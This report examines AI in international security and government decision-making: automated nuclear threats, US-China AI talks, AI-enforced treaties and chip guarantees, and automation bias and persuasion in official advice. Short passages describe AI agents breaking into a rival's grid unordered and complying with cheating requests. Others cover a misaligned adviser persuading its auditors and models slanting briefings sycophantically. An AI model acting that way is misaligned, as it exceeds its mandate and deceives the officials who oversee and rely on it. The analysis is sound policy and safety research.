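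The scenario also gives the automated threat an advantage it might not have in reality. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, and the enemy would suspect a bluff or a hidden override.

Making the threat also has drawbacks. In the first experiment, explicit threats of either kind made people see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. Members of the public also thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation, by over 13 percentage points, though the MPs' answers showed no significant difference. Fear of an accident could help the government making the threat, because it gives the other side another reason to retreat. But automating a threat works only if the other government can still choose to back down. If both governments automated their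 threats, a false alarm on either side could start a war that neither leader could stop.

### What states have agreed

Governments have begun to promise that people will stay in control. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. But that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal".

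The Los Angeles Times overstates this by describing it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The two presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not rule out AI in early warning, in planning or in the summary that a president reads before deciding. A president could therefore launch because an AI system wrongly reported an attack, without breaking the promise.

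Schwartz and Horowitz list Britain, France, the United States and China as having committed to limit AI in nuclear command. They don't list Russia, which inherited Perimeter. These commitments are also difficult to check. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear arms control relied on physical measurements, such as the radiation from a warhead, and that nothing comparable exists for AI systems.

Sullivan said the next American administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026. Anthropic then unveiled Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that it alarmed both governments. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI that September during trade consultations. Days later, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set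 up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two governments published nearly identical sentences about the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

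Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the US or China. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The Brookings scholar Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks should settle which incidents the two sides must report, how fast, and what happens if one side fails to report.

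On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", in remarks quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

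This understanding covers far more than the 2024 promise, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in form because, as VOA notes, it doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. Nobody has defined a "major" action, so a navy could claim that a drone firing on a patrol boat was a minor one.

The armed forces have also made some progress. Defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In early December an agreement on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. In a joint statement, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders also mentioned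 reducing nuclear risks. The Taiwanese news site udn reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November.

A working channel between governments could give each one information that doesn't come from its own sensors. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could call to say that nobody had ordered it, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, wrote in November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

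## The case for agreements between states that AI systems enforce

The United States and China have promised to keep people in control of certain military decisions, but neither government can easily check whether the other is complying. A state that kept such a promise while its rival broke it could end up worse off than if neither had made one. Supporters of AI-enforced agreements think AI systems could do some of the monitoring, interpretation or execution, which would make it safer for a state to keep an agreement. The proposals range from an auditor that two governments might hire to answer one question to an institution that could outlast both governments.

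### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the computing power they use to train military AI. Each can comply or race, which here means secretly breaking the limit. The table gives an illustrative value for each outcome.

| | State B complies | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A complies | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| State A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

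The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual compliance to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives A 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. Two sensible governments therefore both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying.

Suppose an enforcer detects a violation with probability p and cancels its benefit, which leaves both states at 1. It could do this without punishing anyone, for example by warning the victim early enough for the victim to restart its own programme. A lone violator then gets 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4p on average. This is less than 3 when p exceeds one half, so an enforcer that misses four violations in ten can still make compliance the better choice.

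That result assumes that the other state complies. If the other state races, a complying state gets only p on average, less than the 1 it would get by racing too. Distrust can therefore keep a race going even when the enforcer is fairly good. If A thinks B will comply with probability q, A should comply when q is greater than (1 − p)/(3p − 1).

| Chance of detecting a violation | Average value of violating alone | How likely the rival must be to comply |
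|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | even certainty gives only a tie |
| 60% | 2.6 | more than 50% |
| 75% | 2 | more than 20% |
| 90% | 1.4 | more than about 6% |

A government could sensibly sign an agreement with a rival it deeply distrusts if the enforcer were very good. Most of the designs are meant to make this possible by making violations easier to detect or harder to commit.

### An auditor that keeps secrets

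Human inspectors can detect violations too, but inspectors who see enough to do so will probably also see military secrets. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article published by the Institute for Law and AI, this trade-off between transparency and security has undercut arms control agreements in the past.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an AI auditor that might avoid the trade-off. Two states would hire it jointly and agree on its questions, such as whether any training run in a particular data centre exceeded the limit. The auditor would read one state's records, ask for any that seemed to be missing, and write a report for both governments. In it, the auditor would answer the questions and describe how good its access had been and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The inspected state's data would then be deleted from the auditor's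 servers. The other state would learn whether its rival had kept to the limit, but not what the rival had been training.

An AI auditor could delete the data it had inspected, whereas a human inspector cannot delete her memories. But both states would need good reason to believe that the auditor had deleted the data and had not sent any of it elsewhere. In a more ambitious version, the hardware would prove which program it was running and that it could not leak or keep the data. Robot inspectors might also visit offices and interview staff.

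Forethought places this auditor last in a list of six technologies ordered roughly by how achievable they are. AI systems can already compare an institution's public claims with its internal records fairly reliably, but checking is much harder when the institution deliberately manipulates those records, as a state hiding a violation would. Forethought therefore suggests starting with company accounts, legal documents and supply chains, and building prototypes designed to tell real records from a staged set.

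AI systems could also help states reach a deal for an auditor to check. Each government could brief an AI delegate on what it wants, and the delegates would talk to a neutral mediator that keeps what they tell it confidential. Suppose one government would withdraw its patrols from a disputed island in return for fishing rights, and the other would grant those rights, but neither wants to make the first offer because it might look weak. The mediator could propose the exchange if both were willing and say nothing if only one was.

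Governments could still bluff. Economists have shown that no mediator can always make honesty each side's best strategy without giving up some good deals. A government might therefore exaggerate how much it needs its patrols to get more for withdrawing them. Forethought hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps much, or in which governments find it hard to tell when lying would help.

Simple AI mediators already exist, such as the Habermas Machine from 2024, which drafts statements that a group of people with different opinions might accept. People could already try automated negotiation on small matters such as the office thermostat. High-stakes negotiations, however, need security that doesn't exist, and nobody has worked out how to make an AI delegate serve a person's real interests instead of telling them what they want to hear.

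States that make a deal might disagree about whether one of them has broken it. In Forethought's design for arbitration, an AI adjudicator first reads the agreement and asks the parties to confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arises, the adjudicator gathers records, questions both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable views and explains its decision. A party that dislikes the result can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger fee to involve human auditors, and can eventually go to court.

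Language models can already do basic versions of these steps, but they may lack the judgement for important cases. They also can't handle conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world. This is a serious problem in a dispute between navies, where each side may produce a radar track showing that the other's boat crossed the line.

Courts are also less useful between states, because no court can force a powerful government to obey. States could partly make up for this by depositing money with a neutral country, for the adjudicator to release if one of them broke the agreement. In the example above, a deposit worth 1 to a violator would reduce the detection rate needed from 50% to 40%.

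Forethought expects AI tools for making and enforcing agreements to help nations avoid wars, because it is currently too hard to negotiate many mutually beneficial deals, monitor them or settle disputes about them. Making deals easier could also help people with harmful aims, since a confidential auditor that helped two governments trust each other could do the same for a cartel or a group planning a coup.

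### Agents that obey a treaty

If AI agents do more of a state's work, they may also break treaties on its behalf. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their state's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. It adapts a proposal by O'Keefe and others for "law-following AI", which would refuse to break domestic law.

The article calls agents that are loyal to a state but ignore the law "henchmen". An agent told to protect the national power grid might break into a rival's grid because it calculated that this would be useful. No official would have ordered the intrusion, but the rival could not know that and would probably assume one had. AI agents also have less reason than human officials to refuse illegal work, since they do not face prosecution or foreign sanctions. In experiments the article cites, AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than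 people did. A government that meant to keep a treaty could therefore find it harder to convince other states of this.

Suppose a treaty forbids cyberattacks on power grids, and an official asks a treaty-following agent how a rival's grid would cope with a cold winter. The agent could check its plan in five steps:

1. It looks for parts of the task that might raise a treaty issue. Reading published statistics would not, but entering the grid operator's network might.
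2. It finds the relevant provision and considers what "cyberattack" could mean there.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a court named in the treaty, and ranks the possible interpretations.
4. It estimates how likely its plan is to be a breach, and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
5. It goes ahead if the risk is low enough. Otherwise it refuses and may suggest another method, such as using only the published statistics.

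Doing a full analysis before every action would be slow and expensive. Agents could follow rules of thumb in routine cases, as law-abiding people do, and save the full analysis for doubtful ones. They could also look up how other agents had handled similar tasks.

The treaty could look much like any other, provided the agents could read it in digital form. States could even have their agents treat a legally non-binding statement as binding. Because AI systems can search very long documents quickly, negotiators could include far more detail than usual. They might write separate rules for particular military bases or undersea cables, or rules that apply only if someone invents a certain technology. However, extra detail takes time to negotiate and creates more chances for one clause to contradict another.

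#### Interpreting the treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider how the parties have applied it since, and can consult records of the negotiations if the meaning is still unclear. A treaty-following agent would therefore need access to reliable records, and the treaty would have to state its purpose clearly. An agent given only the list of banned actions might use a loophole that defeats that purpose.

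Two agents could also interpret the same sentence differently. States would probably want their agents to behave somewhat like government lawyers, who often look for a defensible interpretation that suits their client, whereas a judge looks for the best one. Small differences might be tolerable, but larger ones could bring back the disputes that the agents were supposed to prevent.

States could reduce this problem by writing their own rules of interpretation and setting up a special court. Its human judges could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose, and the agents would follow their decisions. If "cyberattack" turned out to be ambiguous, the judges could settle what it covers for every state's agents at once. People would keep final authority over the treaty's meaning and could adapt it to new circumstances. But the judges would have considerable power, and a state might withdraw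 if it thought they had strayed too far from the original deal.

#### Who is responsible

If an agent broke the treaty anyway, someone would need to be held responsible. Possibly nobody would be, because current law might treat the agent neither as a legal person nor as part of the state that deployed it. A clever agent might even reason that the treaty binds only states and so does not apply to it.

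*Treaty-Following AI* considers several solutions. States could negotiate new liability rules, as they did for objects in space, but this would be slow. They could give AI agents legal personality under international law, but that might let governments blame the agents for their actions. Legal personality under national law would work but isn't necessary.

The paper favors treating the agent's conduct as the state's own. It relies on articles drawn up in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, which make a state responsible for conduct on its instructions or under its direction or control. A ministry's agent fits this rule fairly well, because it follows the ministry's instructions and cannot run without computers that the ministry provides.

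One obstacle is the commission's comment that people must play some part, even if only by failing to act, in any conduct of a state. The article suggests that deploying or instructing the AI agent could count as that part, though not every lawyer agrees. The simplest safeguard would be a treaty clause making each state responsible for its AI agents.

#### What exists and what it might achieve

Some components of this design already exist. AI companies train models to follow written principles, which they call "constitutions" or "model specs". Scale AI, an American company, says it trained its military model, Defense Llama, on material that includes the laws of war. In 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented dispute between states. The entries received average to superior scores, some of them nearly perfect,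 although judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, language models correctly described how to identify customary international law, meaning rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. But the models did not use that method to reach their own answers. They relied on material such as reports by non-profit organisations rather than evidence of state practice. States could respond to this weakness by testing an agent until they were satisfied with its decisions, regardless of the reasoning behind them.

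The article itself concludes that current agents are probably too brittle and unreliable for this role. Treaties written to guide such agents are still only a proposal.

If the technology worked, states might need fewer inspections, because the limits would be built into the agents. The technology could also make promises about the distant future more believable. For example, a country that leads in AI might promise to share the profits with a weaker one, which may fear that the leader will stop paying once it is too powerful for anyone to object. If the leader's own agents managed the payments and refused to stop them, the weaker country would have more reason to believe the promise.

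But the weaker country would also need to know that the leader had not replaced those agents with others that obeyed every order. The chips that run the agents could be built to provide proof of this.

### Chips that enforce limits

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", examine how security hardware added to AI chips could support agreements between states. Each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which could block certain computations and prove what the chip had computed without revealing everything about the work. Most of this would be ordinary security engineering rather than AI, but it could show which AI models a state was training or using.

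Neither of two rival states would trust a security chip designed by the other. They could design one together, or each could supply a processor and have the device lock itself if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, and about a 10% chance if there were 100. Sampling is therefore better at catching a secret training programme, which needs many tampered chips, than the theft of a powerful model, which might need only one.

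Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips prove that a state is following the rules, but they don't stop it from breaking them. The other states have to respond if the proof stops or reveals a violation. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a very large model that has not passed safety checks. They accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states have signed them cryptographically, so no government can suddenly release its own chips from the limits.

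#### Why weaker enforcement might be more stable

The ruleset sounds safer, but Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably keep the peace better. They use a simple model of a race between two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning the race is worth W. Losing is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe such as a major war or the loss of control over AI. If c is the chance of a catastrophe and f is the first violator's chance of winning without one, breaking the agreement is worth:

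W × (1 − c) × f

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A state then benefits from breaking the agreement first only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. The 10% figure is an assumption, though the researchers compare it with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%.

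The comparison between the two agreements depends mainly on f. Verification alone can be harder to exploit than a ruleset because the other state can leave the agreement more easily. Suppose one state secretly discovers how to switch off the limits on its chips. Under a ruleset, its rival's chips would still block the forbidden work, and the violator could refuse to sign any update that would remove their limits. Under verification alone, the rival could use its chips without restriction as soon as it noticed the violation. If this reduced the violator's chance of winning from 85% to 55%, the value of breaking the agreement would fall from 1.15 to 0.74 in the first example.

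A verification-based agreement could also collapse very quickly, because both states would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race. Aarne and Petrie accept that a ruleset would be better if a violator could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could react, but in April 2025 they did not find that scenario particularly plausible.

Their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than nuclear war. They recognise that this is unrealistic and that a more realistic assumption could make breaking the agreement more tempting. The model is more useful for showing why quick detection matters than for predicting whether a particular agreement would hold.

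#### What the chips might guarantee

Aarne and Petrie give another reason to expect more stable relations. A country that is strong today but falling behind in AI may be tempted to use its army before it loses its advantage. It would have less reason to do so if it could count on keeping some say over how its rival used AI.

States could agree to a balance-of-power guarantee, which would stop any of them from getting too far ahead. They might limit the computing power used for training, share their best models or give one another a veto over major new projects. Alternatively, they could agree to a sovereignty guarantee, under which a leading state could keep its advantage but would promise not to threaten others, for instance by making their nuclear deterrents useless. Leading states would prefer a sovereignty guarantee. States that are falling behind might insist on a balance-of-power guarantee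 while they still have enough power to bargain, since a promise not to build known weapons may not cover ones nobody has imagined yet.

Security processors already exist, including open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra that outsiders can examine. But commercial security hardware usually only has to resist attackers much weaker than a hostile state. The full system is still a proposal, and some of its rules may be impossible to write. For example, a chip in a drone might not be able to detect whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs. Aarne and Petrie also offer what they call one of their most speculative ideas, that states could train military drones to refuse offensive missions and prove to each other that they had done so.

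### Institutions built to last

An agreement can also fail because a later government no longer wants it. If each of two states has a 10% chance of abandoning a treaty in any decade, the treaty has a 35% chance of surviving 50 years, even if neither ever cheats.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that institutions run by AGI could faithfully pursue a chosen goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goal could be, for example, to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or to ensure that people make future decisions democratically. The paper argues that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them.

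The institution would first have to preserve the goal. With only a written ban, later readers have to guess what its drafters would have thought about weapons the drafters had never heard of. The founders could instead store whole AI systems that understood the ban and could judge new cases. Computers can already correct small errors in stored data, and keeping copies in many places would protect the systems from local disasters.

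The institution would then have to carry out the goal. Human officials have personal ambitions and eventually retire, whereas AI systems could in principle do all the work solely to serve the institution's purpose. Their values might still change as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could regularly return them to an earlier, tested state, or start a fresh copy of the original system to judge difficult cases.

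It could also ask many systems important questions and follow the majority's answer. If 11 systems each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But as with a second attack detector, this helps only if the mistakes are independent.

Finally, the institution would have to survive both natural disasters and attempts to stop it. Copies around the world would help it recover from disasters, but human opponents would be a greater threat. Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. This would take far more surveillance than ordinary treaty monitoring, and governments would have to trust one another a great deal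 to hand over so much power.

No institution of this kind exists. Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The institution would also need a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the intended goal, which did not exist when they wrote. They suspect researchers could find one with enough time and effort, but warn that if AI keeps advancing without one, misaligned systems could end up in charge.

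Their argument is about stability in general, but it also applies to the commitment problem between rivals. A president who trusts a rival's current leader may still fear the next one, and that fear can be a reason to build weapons or even attack early. An institution that enforced a ban no matter who was in power would weaken that reason.

Finnveden and colleagues write that the same permanence could threaten humanity's whole future if the founders chose the wrong goal. But they point out that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. For instance, its founders could let member states change the weapons ban by a vote, though a later majority might then abolish it.

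## Whether officials who review AI advice still make the decision

Governments that hand work to AI systems usually promise that a person will make the final decision. Ukraine's digital ministry has promised this for its tool that assesses bills, Albania's prime minister for procurement, and the American and Chinese presidents for nuclear weapons. But an official who approves whatever the system recommends isn't really making the decision. A fair test of whether she made it is whether she would probably have noticed and chosen differently if the advice had been wrong.

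Researchers can run this test by deliberately giving people wrong advice. They have found that people follow some of it, though they also reject correct advice. The experiments are less informative about advice that contains no false statements but favors one side, which may be a worse problem in a ministry.

### Wrong advice about an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. A supposed teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that the researchers had randomly made right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer. Each participant did ten rounds, some without advice.

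Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge overrate it, and people with a lot of knowledge have learned its limits. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which is discouraging for the use of AI advice in a crisis.

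These figures alone don't measure automation bias, because some of the changes were sensible. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to a teammate.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good changes of answer from bad ones. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the civilians did so in 9.0%.

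Those percentages understate the risk because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2% of the time, even with the evidence against it in front of them.

Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They put the rate of rejection at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but the true rate is probably much lower. Each cadet had five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so the whole group should have had about 524 trials with advice. The paper counts 516, which suggests that it includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and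 kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

Ignoring a machine can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Horowitz and Kahn give an example of trusting a machine too much. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisation's habit of leaving the system on its automated settings had made the accidents more likely. A soldier who follows such a habit may not be biased, since the people who wrote the procedure have already decided how much to trust the machine.

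Training may not explain the cadets' better results, although the researchers lean towards that explanation. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar, and they were better at recognising the aircraft. The difference in results remained after a statistical adjustment for skill and knowledge of AI, but no adjustment can make up for the lack of a comparison group of cadets without the training. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, which suggests good judgement, while the young civilians made almost no distinction.

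Better AI may not help people stay alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a drafting tool makes a serious mistake in ten of every hundred briefings and reviewers catch half of them, five bad briefings reach the minister. If a new version makes only two mistakes but the reviewers have stopped checking, two bad briefings reach the minister. The minister is better off, even though the reviewers contribute nothing. A ministry could reasonably accept this, but it should not then describe the reviewers as a safeguard.

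### Advice that suits the reader

Officials may also use advice selectively. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence and came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias.

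The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

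In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither tendency. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that discriminated against foreigners. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result suggests that officials can avoid both tendencies when they are alert, but it is little evidence of how they behave when there has been no recent scandal.

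*‘Just like I thought’* reports a similar result to the second experiment among Dutch police officers, who used a realistic imitation of a system that recommends where to police. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers could be a useful check on a faulty system, but a fair system would do little to correct a prejudiced officer, because he would ignore recommendations he disagreed with.

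Officials who use AI advice selectively still make the decision, but they can make it look better supported than it is. Suppose a minister has already decided to cap the number of holiday lets. She skims an AI summary that reports little support for a cap, and the following week quotes another that reports some. The decision is entirely hers, but parliament hears that an impartial analysis supports it. Anyone who hopes AI will correct ministers' mistaken views has to explain why a minister would listen when it contradicts her.

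All these experiments used short verdicts or predictions, whereas officials now mostly receive paragraphs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the fluent explanations language models give with their advice make it seem more credible. It cites a review by Passi and Vorvoreanu of about 60 studies, which found that users tend to adopt AI advice without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnoses, though the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the software and whether users have to answer for the result. A civil servant who expects a select committee to question her may well check advice more carefully than a student identifying aeroplanes for course credit. An experiment that gave working officials a language model's briefings,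 some of them wrong, would be far more informative than any of these experiments.

### When the adviser argues back

Unlike a score on a screen, a language model can argue for its advice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasively AI systems and people argue. The researchers, several of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments in which AI systems or people tried to persuade 6,923 participants across 18,978 text conversations.

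In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

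| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

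The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can produce. It answered almost at once and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An office could apply this finding by asking its AI tools for shorter answers. But few junior ministers have faced an adviser as persuasive as even the limited AI, which matched some of the world's best debaters after they had done 16 hours of paid preparation.

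These experiments don't show that AI already persuades officials. The systems had instructions to persuade, whereas officials normally ask for a summary. The participants were members of the public with no department to consult, and a change in a rating is very different from a change in policy. The last experiment did involve a real choice, however, and AI raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. Being persuaded also isn't necessarily an error, since someone who hears more relevant facts should sometimes change her mind.

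The findings matter most if somebody has tampered with the adviser or if its aims differ from the government's. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could persuade its own auditors. An official who doubted such a system's advice might ask it to justify itself, which would give it a chance to use its greatest strength, persuasive argument.

### How advice gets slanted before anyone reads it

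A reviewer can check the statements in a briefing, but any slant may come from the question that produced it. One cause is sycophancy. The wording of a request often shows which answer the user hopes for, and a model may slant the briefing toward that answer.

In one of the small tests that Marsh ran with his colleague Michele Loi, a policy analyst asked a model to draft replies to two German politicians' offices before a parliamentary hearing on regulating AI. Each reply had to include an "evidence-based assessment" of which position had better support. The model wrote, with medium confidence in both cases, that the evidence favoured strong regulation in its reply to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and caution about sweeping regulation in its reply to the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat.

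Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the two emails also described different worries, about powerful companies in Esken's case and the burden on small firms in Merz's, and the analyst had asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the example can't show the effect of the name alone. It may be more realistic as a result, since officials who follow the common advice to give a chatbot plenty of context will mention both the minister and what the minister cares about. In other tests, a similar change did not cause a reversal, or the model pointed out that the request assumed a particular answer.

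A fact-checker would probably have passed both replies, because each side has respectable arguments. Only someone who compared the replies would notice the problem, and Esken's staff would not normally see what Merz's staff received.

The model's rating of an argument also depended on who was said to have written it. Marsh and Loi asked it to rate a short case for nuclear power from 0 to 1. It gave the text 0.78 when they attributed it to an economics institute at a Swiss university, but 0.58 when they attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The rating fell because the model treated the foundation as an unlikely author. That might be a good reason to check the attribution, but it is a poor reason to think less of the argument. Many people would instead conclude that a case strong enough to convince an opponent of nuclear power deserves more attention.

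Framing can slant advice too, as it did when Zhang and colleagues replaced chances of success with chances of failure. An official who asks "What are the risks of licensing holiday lets?" will get a list of risks, while a colleague who asks how licensing could help residents will get a list of benefits. If both pass on their answers without the questions, their director will think they reached different conclusions from the evidence.

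Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. Suppose an AI system condenses 4,000 replies about holiday lets into one page. It accurately reports that landlords worry about costs and tenants about rents, but it leaves out 30 replies from a village whose only shop needs visitors to stay open. Nothing on the page is false, so checking every sentence would not reveal the omission. The reviewer would have to read a good sample of the replies, and even that could easily miss 30 in 4,000. Asking for a shorter page would make omissions more likely. According to Marsh, some research also suggests that telling a chatbot to be concise can make its answers less accurate. This is a problem for an office that wants short answers to avoid being swayed by long ones.

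Human advisers also slant their summaries, as former ministers have complained. But a minister learns that one official always defends the Treasury and another dislikes landlords, and can allow for it. She can't easily allow for a model's slant when it depends on how a junior official phrased the question.

### Five advisers with one mistake

Ministers often protect themselves against bad advice by asking several people. As with attack detectors, this works well only if the mistakes are independent.

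Suppose five independent advisers each answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three advisers are wrong. The chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. For exactly four it is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.045%, and for all five it is 0.001%. These add up to about 0.86%, so following the majority of five advisers instead of a single adviser cuts the risk of a wrong answer by more than nine-tenths.

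If all five officials ask the same language model, which is also wrong 10% of the time, and pass on its answer, they all give the minister the same advice. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, and the minister has only one opinion to rely on, even though five officials signed it.

Most offices would fall between these cases. The next table assumes the advisers all rely on the same model for some share of questions and think independently about the rest.

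| Share of questions on which all five rely on the model | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| All | 10% |

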